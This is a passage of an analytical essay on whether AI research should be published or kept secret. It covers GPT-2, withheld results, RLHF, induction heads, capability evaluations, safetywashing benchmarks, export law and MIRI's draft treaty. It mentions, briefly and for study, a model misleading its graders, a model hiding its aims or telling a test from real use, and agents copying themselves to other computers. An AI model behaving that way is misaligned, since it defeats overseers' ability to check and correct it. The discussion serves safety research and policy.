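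GPT-2 is a poor test of whether secrecy can delay AGI, because OpenAI withheld the model for nine months but published the idea behind it. Its paper showed that a larger transformer trained on more text learns to do tasks that nobody trained it for. Other developers could act on this at once, and in August 2019 Nvidia announced a model of the same general type with 8.3 billion parameters. Announcing GPT-2 did far more to encourage larger models than withholding it could have done to slow them.

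### How long secrets last

The time that others took to find withheld knowledge varied widely in these cases.

| What was withheld | Who had it, and when | When another group had it | What that group knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon's suitability for reactors | Columbia physicists, 1940 | German scientists did not find it during the war | They tested carbon but got the wrong answer |
| A workable hydrogen bomb design | United States, 1951 | Soviet Union, which tested a similar design in 1955 | The Americans had tested such a weapon |
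| Practical public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT researchers, 1977 | Diffie and Hellman had published the general idea |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974, and the NSA earlier | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | Very little |
| A model as large as GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | Several groups by August 2019 | OpenAI had published a description |

Groups that knew more about what they were looking for generally found it faster. This fits the rapid spread of reasoning models after OpenAI announced o1, and suggests that withholding details does little to slow others once a developer has shown that something works. Money and the number of people searching also matter, and five cases, chosen because they were well documented, are not enough to separate the effects of these factors.

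Those records probably also overrepresent failed secrecy, because leaks lead to court cases and newspaper stories, and historians have little to study when nobody finds a secret. Outsiders learned how long IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis only because other people rediscovered it. Holloway began his research with little more than official Soviet statements and American intelligence, and could interview participants only when the Soviet Union opened up in the late 1980s.

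Case histories can still show how withholding fails and that it sometimes works, as it probably did with the carbon measurement. They aren't enough to estimate how often it works, because some successes may still be secret. For example, an AI company may have kept an important training method to itself for years without outsiders knowing it existed.

### What AI companies now withhold

AI companies used to publish far more about their leading models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

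Google DeepMind has also become more restrictive about publishing. In April 2025, current and former researchers told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its internal review and imposed a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They also said it was reluctant to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. One former employee could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. If rivals take about six months to rediscover an idea, as Cottier guessed for GPT-3, a six-month delay would preserve most of the advantage of secrecy while still letting researchers publish.

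The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models, risks and effects. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of this fall may come from changes in the scoring criteria and the addition of four companies that all scored in the bottom half. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, which is hard to explain by new criteria alone. Meta, which once published a logbook of its training failures, released no technical report for Llama 4.

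Scores also varied widely around the average. IBM scored 95 and gave enough detail for outside researchers to reproduce its training data, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies can release a model's parameters without saying much about how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba offer open-weight models, but Stanford HAI describes the three companies as quite opaque.

AI start-ups publish little in scientific journals or as preprints. In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis, who studies how science works, and his colleagues examined all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026) summarises the preprint in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. The researchers counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author worked for the company, which usually indicates a leading role.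 More than half of the companies had no such papers. Together, the companies produced 2,077, and they accounted for only one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. But Ioannidis and colleagues did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies use to announce their work. Their sample also leaves out Google and Meta, and many of the start-ups in it probably apply AI without doing much research on it. The study is good evidence that these companies contribute little to the scientific literature, but it cannot show how much useful knowledge they are hiding or whether they used to publish more.

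### Commercial and safety motives

AI companies have a strong commercial reason to keep methods secret. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas quoted by 许, contrasts AI companies with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. An AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but its competitors built products on the idea and, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out in the same article, nobody paid Google to use it.

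Interviews with researchers also suggest that commercial motives dominate. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

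Interviewees cited competitive advantage as a reason for keeping models internal in 12 interviews, and a shortage of compute in 10. They cited security or a wish to stop capabilities spreading in only six, and this category included the fear that competitors would copy a model by distillation. The interviewees were making predictions about models rather than reporting why companies withhold papers, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. But the interviews support what the index suggests about motives.

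What companies withhold also suggests that information hazards are not their only concern. If they were, companies would hide powerful training methods and publish freely about risks, failures and effects on society. But Stanford HAI found that ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, such as energy and water use. Energy figures might help a rival estimate training compute, but they would not teach anyone how to train a model. Companies are more likely to withhold this information to avoid criticism or protect their business.

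Commercial secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous methods as much as secrecy meant for safety, because rivals don't learn the method in either case. The motive matters more for what happens later. A company that withholds a method for profit has reason to use it as fast as it can, and to publish it once publicity or recruitment becomes more valuable than secrecy. Such secrecy may keep rivals behind without giving anyone more time for safety work.

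### What secrecy hides from the public

Critics of withholding research argue that it hides the evidence people need to judge how dangerous AI is. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix call private development inside companies a serious threat to society. If a company first uses its most capable model to speed up its own research, the public and the government may not know what the model can do until the company has built something stronger. The people Field and colleagues interviewed raised undisclosed progress and the concentration of power more often than any other concerns, and almost all of them favoured some form of transparency in response.

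Outside checks can also reveal that a company's claims are false. Ioannidis was an early critic of Theranos, a blood-testing company that had published almost no peer-reviewed research and turned out to be fraudulent. He asks how anyone can tell whether AI companies' scientific claims are true and reproducible if the companies do not publish. Users can test a released model themselves, which makes outright fraud harder than it was for Theranos, but they cannot test a model that a company keeps internal or check the company's account of how it trained a model.

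Defenders of secrecy can reply that the public does not need a training recipe to debate AI policy, just as Judge Warren thought that readers did not need a weapon design to debate disarmament. That is a strong argument for withholding methods but a weak one for withholding test results, accidents or estimates of risk. The two kinds of information can be hard to separate, because an investigator may need to know how a company trained a model to work out why it behaves dangerously. The suspicions about the Data Encryption Standard lasted for years partly because outsiders could see the finished design but not the reasons for it.

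Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks both open and secret research may speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems. Publication helps more developers make progress, and secrecy lets one company continue without scrutiny. A policy that changed only the number of papers would therefore address only part of the problem.

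One compromise is to let independent evaluators see confidential information and publish what they conclude about the risks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over this arrangement. Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, according to two people who knew about the talks. Both companies had recently promised evaluators independence. They were worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators working inside their offices might take them to a competitor.

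Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms until those firms were familiar with its models. OpenAI said it had no wish to approve reports as a whole. Its usual practice was to take out confidential details, and evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

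The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. People involved in the talks discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working for two laboratories at once. Those measures would protect training methods without giving a company power over an evaluator's conclusions. A right to approve the whole report would also let the company remove findings that were embarrassing but would not help anyone build a model.

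## Why safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart

A laboratory that wants to publish its safety research and withhold its capability research has to decide which category each paper belongs to. Bostrom favoured sharing safety techniques as long as this revealed little else. That condition is hard to meet because a method for making a model behave well can also make it more useful, an explanation of how a model works can suggest a better design, and a test of a model's abilities can show its builders what to improve.

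### Training on human feedback

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow them better. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

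InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in most of these tests. On tasks where the model had to rely on a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, although it did no better on two tests of bias.

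The same training made the model much more useful. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed much of it by mixing in some of the kind of training GPT-3 originally had. RLHF therefore seems to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use without adding many new ones.

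*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that this training lowered small models' performance on many tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it did. Models that had already trained on computer code also became better at programming.

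Bai and colleagues collected two sets of human judgments. In the first, workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the second, they tried to provoke it into harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, so that the team could train against it. Models trained only on the first set were far easier to provoke than models trained on both. A developer can therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a product more helpful and leave out much of the safety benefit. When the paper appeared, Anthropic had released its helpfulness data but not yet its harmlessness data.

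OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method at OpenAI, later debated its effects with a critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Both were willing to treat this as roughly 2 to 5% of a year's AI investment, broadly defined. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, reasoning that more of the new money would go directly towards AGI and that the release had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

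These guesses are about ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. The critic attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training the model on good example conversations, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, so his figure for the research would be well below his figure for ChatGPT. The critic replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023, showed how poor the alternatives were. But this relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

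Defenders of the research also argue that nobody can study how a basic safety method fails until somebody has built it. For example, a model might learn to mislead the people who grade its answers, and researchers can examine this more convincingly in a real system than in theory. If that is right, some of the safety gain from RLHF comes from later work on its weaknesses, and comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 will not measure that gain.

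### Interpretability and better designs

*Interpretability* researchers study how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. Safety researchers hope that this work will eventually let them detect a model that is hiding its aims. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it. They argued that this copying explains most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

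By December, researchers mostly at Stanford had used this work to improve a competing design, the *state space model*, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the calculation this design needs, but quadruples the calculation for attention. However, state space models were worse than transformers at predicting text. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small models two puzzles closely related to the ones in Olsson's work (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). In the first, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. In the second, it read letters paired with numbers and then had to give the number paired with one of the letters.

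| Design | Recall after a marker | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

The two older state space models, Gated State Spaces and S4D, could not reliably remember a particular symbol or compare symbols from different places in the text. Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do both. One part stores the last few symbols, and another can hold a symbol for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies their outputs by other signals from the text, which lets it check whether two symbols match.

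The improvement also appeared on real text. Researchers measure prediction by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The better of the older models scored 24.0, a transformer scored 20.6 and H3 scored 21.0, which closed about 88% of the gap between them. A hybrid that kept two layers of attention scored 19.6. Larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

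This is good evidence that interpretability can help people design better models, but weaker evidence that Olsson's work made H3 arrive sooner. The second puzzle came from older research, H3 also borrowed from earlier work on forms of attention that need less computation, and another group might have diagnosed the same weaknesses without knowing about induction heads. The review *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H3's software as a direct ancestor of later efficient code for such models, but that software came from work on using chips efficiently, not from interpretability. DeepSeek-V3, released two years after H3, was still a transformer.

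The safety gain is harder to demonstrate, because knowing how a model copies text is only a small step towards understanding its aims. The capability gain was difficult to foresee, because a reviewer would have had to guess that an explanation of transformers would become a test for competing architectures. The Berkeley physicists who published the first step towards plutonium missed a similar connection.

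### Tests of what models can do

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, for example whether an agent can copy itself to another computer. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano focuses on language model agents and argues that publishing such results makes AI safer on balance. He wrote the piece at the request of ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR.

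Christiano's main reason is that people take too few precautions when they underestimate a model. A company may protect a model's files poorly because it thinks a stolen copy would do little harm, or trust a safety test because it wrongly believes the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments respond to what AI can do, but outsiders know much less about this than the people who build it. Christiano thinks realistic improvements in public understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

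Publishing evaluations can also speed up capability research. Impressive results attract investment, and researchers can use a list of failures to decide what to fix. An evaluator has to build a good agent around a model to find out what the model can do, so a full report may include small improvements in agent design. ARC Evals limited this risk in August 2023 by describing its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing the transcripts or the details of its agents. Paul Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share much more.

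He made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from faster progress. He had no measurements of either. In his history of GPT-3, Cottier ranked publicity about what the model could do first among the things that helped other developers catch up, which gives some reason to think the harm can be large. But that publicity concerned a new and surprising ability. An evaluation that confirms what rival developers already know would speed them up much less, and could still inform a government.

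### What safety benchmarks measure

Safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research when progress in one automatically looks like progress in the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Safetywashing* using *benchmarks*, standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis, which finds the main pattern in a table of scores, to give each model a single capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores on those tests.

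Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always has the better safety score, zero means no overall relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score worse. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

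| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
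| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could raise such a score by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. They add that people often label work as safety research because a safety team did it, or because the label helps with publicity or grants.

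Small choices in how to measure a property can change the result completely. A model is well *calibrated* if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, which averages:

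*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the extra term is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Lower Brier scores are better, so the first model gets a better score just because it is right more often.

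A high correlation shows that more capable models get better safety scores, not that safety research improves capability. InstructGPT, for instance, did better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3, which had the same architecture, so model size cannot explain the improvement. A low correlation does not prove that a paper is harmless, because a method that makes models resist jailbreaks might also teach readers something useful about training. The study is most useful as a warning against judging a paper by its label, since Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about which benchmarks would be separate from capability were often wrong.

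Later studies also found that some safety benchmarks follow capability, but the relationship varies. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

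One example is BBQ, a popular test of bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other tests of bias. When companies release a model, this score is often the only measure of bias they report.

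Some safety properties, however, were distinct from capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and capability did not explain this trade-off. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose to use dangerous abilities, also found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general quality.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such correlations can mislead. It studied R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Across 21 models, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. In an earlier test of just nine models, that second correlation had been 0.85. R-Judge's official score is also flawed, because a program that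 called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

A developer could not reliably use these numbers to decide what to publish. They depend on the choice of models and scoring rule, and they measure finished models, whereas the decision whether to publish a method depends on what readers could do with it.

### What machine learning researchers think

Many researchers are willing to consider some restraint. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In all, 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it, but only 20% agreed strongly. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted it to have higher priority.

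The respondents were much less willing to keep methods private. Of those who answered each question, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same about the trained model. Many thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code and training data. These views make sense if the concern is misuse, since a criminal may need a working model. They offer little protection against AGI arriving sooner, because a well-equipped rival may need only the high-level description. In Bostrom's terms, researchers were more open to restricting data hazards than idea hazards.

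The survey took place in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 and before GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Only 17% of the people contacted took part, and they were more likely than the others to work at universities. Researchers who mainly build products may also be underrepresented because they publish less at these conferences.

Self-reported views are good evidence of which rules researchers might accept. They do not reliably predict what researchers would do when a rule threatened their own paper, because people can agree with a general principle without giving anything up. They also cannot show whether review would reduce harm, because a researcher may know a method well and still be unable to predict who will use it.

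### Whether safety researchers should publish

Some people who worry about AGI think that safety researchers should publish almost nothing about AI. They argue that a safe design must exist before anyone builds an unsafe AGI, so a paper should be published only if it helps safety research more than it helps capability research. They think few papers pass this test, because building some kind of AGI is easier than building a safe one, and many more people are attempting the easier task.

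On this view, calling an idea dangerous does not make it safe to discuss, since readers learn from the warning that the idea is powerful. Repeating an already public idea can also be an attention hazard. Advocates would share technical ideas only with people they trust, and in public they would mostly try to persuade AI developers to slow down.

Christiano defends publishing information about what models can do, along with details of agent design that are hard to separate from it, but he does not claim that every safety paper should be public. He and other defenders of openness still disagree with advocates of secrecy about several things that affect any publication decision.

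Safety research may depend more on open discussion than capability research does. A capability researcher can often check an idea by training a model and seeing whether its score improves. Someone with a theory about how a model might deceive its developers has no such simple test, and may need critics to point out mistakes. Secrecy also makes it harder to involve university researchers and to persuade governments. Advocates of secrecy accept that it would slow safety research, but argue that a slower effort may still have a better chance of succeeding if it reveals less about how to build AGI. They also argue that much of what people now call safety research does not address the hardest problems. If they are right about that, little of value would be lost by slowing it.

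The ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers supports both the argument for secrecy and the argument for publishing. Suppose that ten people work on capability for every one who works on safety. A published safety insight then reaches ten people who might use it to build AGI for every safety researcher it reaches. But the safety researchers are also too few to add much to capability research by accident. If each contributes a fifth as much to it as a full-time capability researcher, publishing all their work speeds up capability research by only 2%. If secrecy slowed safety research by half, they would lose 50% of their own progress to prevent that 2% speedup. The two percentages would be equal only if each safety researcher contributed five times as much to capability research as a full-time capability researcher.

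The calculation favours publishing most ordinary safety papers, but it relies on averages. A few ideas matter far more than the rest, and RLHF may have been one of them. The small average effect of safety papers is therefore little reassurance about publishing a new training method that clearly works. Defenders of openness also say that ideas are common and that few people know which ones work. A convincing large-scale experiment therefore carries more risk than an untested suggestion in an online discussion, which will usually do nothing.

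They also disagree about how soon others would find an idea. Christiano's example is *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Christiano says people discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Keeping the idea secret would have gained very little time. But he adds that it did not spread widely at first, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because it did not yet work very well. Several people can discover an idea before it is widely used, so a paper that shows it working can still speed up capability research.

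Christiano also thinks that some acceleration now leads to slower progress later. If companies neglect an easy improvement today, they may make it quickly when AI is more valuable and more dangerous. Suppose that each day of faster progress now gives back a fraction *r* of a day later, and that a later day is worth *v* times as much for safety work. The net gain, in days at today's value, is:

*rv* − 1

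For work on agents, Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5, but thought anything from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable. He guessed that *v* was about 2 for technical research and more for policy. If *v* is 2, the result is a loss of one day when *r* is 0, no gain or loss when *r* is 0.5, and a gain of 0.8 days when *r* is 0.9. He was therefore unsure whether speeding up agents was good or bad overall, and advised against doing it deliberately.

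This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. As AGI gets closer, there is less time left for progress to slow down again, so *r* should fall. Christiano also expected agents to be fairly safe because they would work in steps that people could read and would approve of. He wrote this before companies trained reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to a correct answer. His case for informing the public about dangerous abilities does not depend on either assumption, and it has held up better.

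### Secrecy at safety organisations

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of safe AI, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It wanted to avoid helping capability researchers and to let its staff explore ideas without first worrying about whether they could publish them. At the end of 2020 MIRI said its main new line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

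Outsiders cannot tell how much secrecy contributed to MIRI's failure. Critics might have found the problems sooner if they could have read the work, but MIRI had chosen a very difficult subject and might have failed even if it had published. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from other developers.

In July 2022, Conjecture, an AI company in London, published a more flexible policy that sorted projects into secret, private and public, and restricted who could know about each. A policy like this lets a company share some of its safety work, but staff still have to predict which projects will turn out to be dangerous.

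In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues favour keeping some findings in private, time-stamped archives. A laboratory could still release a finding later, and the time stamp would show who made the discovery first, as the original dates did on the delayed fission papers. But safety researchers without access to the archive would lose the chance to find errors.

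According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. That policy would probably not have stopped it from publishing its 2022 papers on human feedback and induction heads. Anthropic presented the work on human feedback as a way to make models helpful and harmless and the work on induction heads as a way to understand them, but other developers could use both to build better models.

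## Rules that try to say which research may be published

Anthropic's policy on capability research applied only to Anthropic, and its own staff decided what it covered. Other people have proposed rules for the whole field, or for every country. The mildest proposals are for researchers to think about possible harm before they publish. The strictest, a draft treaty from MIRI, would require countries that joined it to ban publishing or teaching some kinds of AI research.

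### Norms that researchers set for themselves

*The Tension Between Openness and Prudence in AI Research* (2019), by Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya, and a companion paper on fake images and video describe options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Researchers can vary what they release, when they release it and who receives it. For example, a group could describe its method but withhold the trained model, delay release until someone has built a defence, or give the code only to people who apply for it. These options do more to prevent misuse than to delay AGI.

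Thilo Hagendorff's *Forbidden Knowledge in Machine Learning* (2020) asks when a result is too dangerous to share. He judges this mainly by how easily people could misuse an application and how much harm the misuse could do. His examples include fake video, software that infers someone's personality, and tools that find flaws in programs. A better way of training general models would not clearly meet these criteria, since it can bring AGI closer without anyone misusing it.

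In 2021 the Partnership on AI recommended that researchers report possible harms in their papers and discuss them openly. It advised research leaders to review harms early in a project and praise staff who identify them. It advised conferences and journals to consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. None of these six recommendations specifies which papers to withhold. They can also be used to support publication, as when Meta cited the Partnership's guidelines in releasing the OPT-175B logbook.

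Conferences have adopted some of these ideas. NeurIPS asked authors for a broader impact statement in 2020 and later replaced it with questions in a checklist. One question is about the safeguards that accompany a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers can also refer a paper to ethics specialists. ICML asks for an impact statement, but its 2025 instructions let authors use a standard sentence saying that nothing needs special mention.

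Scher, a researcher at MIRI, gives a fuller statement in his 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, which he presented at an ICML workshop. He acknowledges that the paper could help people evade inspectors, but judges that the benefits outweigh this risk because it adds little to what those people know. That is plausible for this paper, but every group can make the same excuse, as Shevlane and Dafoe warned, and a conference can seldom check whether it is true. Conferences also act late, because many authors have already posted a preprint.

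### What US export law leaves alone

American export rules cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, but they exempt most published research. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* generally excludes unclassified technology and software from the rules once someone has published them. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists textbooks, journal articles, open conferences and unrestricted websites as forms of publication that may qualify.

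The exemption also covers steps towards publication. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets researchers send manuscripts and algorithms to foreign co-authors, journal editors and conference organisers if the researchers intend the work to become public once it is accepted. The exceptions are some encryption software, and software or technology used to produce firearms. Another BIS rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish, but not controlled technology that a company gives them for the work.

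US export control law can treat a company's private documents more strictly than its papers. Suppose an engineer at a California company writes a detailed account of a controlled chip technology. The company may need a licence to email the account to a partner in Shanghai. If the company posts the same account on a public website, it generally needs no licence, even though anyone in Shanghai can then read it. This suits a law meant to protect secrets and leave science open, but it does nothing about research that is dangerous because it is public.

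Recent changes have mostly concerned chips and models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled the parameters of some closed models. The government never enforced that rule.

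The government has also tried to use export law to restrict access to particular models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Newer versions have since gone on sale. An essay in the Harvard Law Review says that export law's exemption for widely available software gave Anthropic a plausible defence and reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

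*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose this kind of control once they publish a model's parameters. Researchers likewise lose it once they publish a paper.

The three leading AI proposals in Congress also focus on models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could restrict research inside companies even without a rule about papers.

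### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's proposal goes much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and they believe building it with present methods could cause human extinction. They want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

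The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much, and Grok 4 used 500 times that much by Epoch AI's estimate. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

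Scher and colleagues give three reasons why these limits would fail on their own, one of which is ordinary progress in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could match Grok 4 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 5.7 years. If it falls tenfold each year, as Anson Ho now guesses, that would take 2.7 years. Inspectors would also have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. With threefold annual progress, after about three and a half to four and a half years one home computer could do the work of 16 of today's H100s. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

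Another reason is that a single idea can unexpectedly bring several years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The last reason is that an approach outside today's machine learning might need so few chips that the limits would not stop it.

The case against relying on compute limits is good, but its dates are too precise. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the measured algorithmic progress comes from using good methods at larger scale. A cap on training would remove that part, and chip controls would make large experiments harder to run. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than threefold a year, but they would keep improving, since many useful ideas need only a few chips to test.

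Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four areas:

- methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed to build it
- ways of training on machines scattered outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits
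- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Better chips are on the list partly because a secret data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

An international body would label research in these areas as controlled or prohibited. Countries would monitor controlled research. They could not carry out or allow prohibited research, or help with it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban would apply to lectures and textbooks as well as new papers. If the transformer were discovered under this ban, its discoverers could not publish the idea or explain it to a class.

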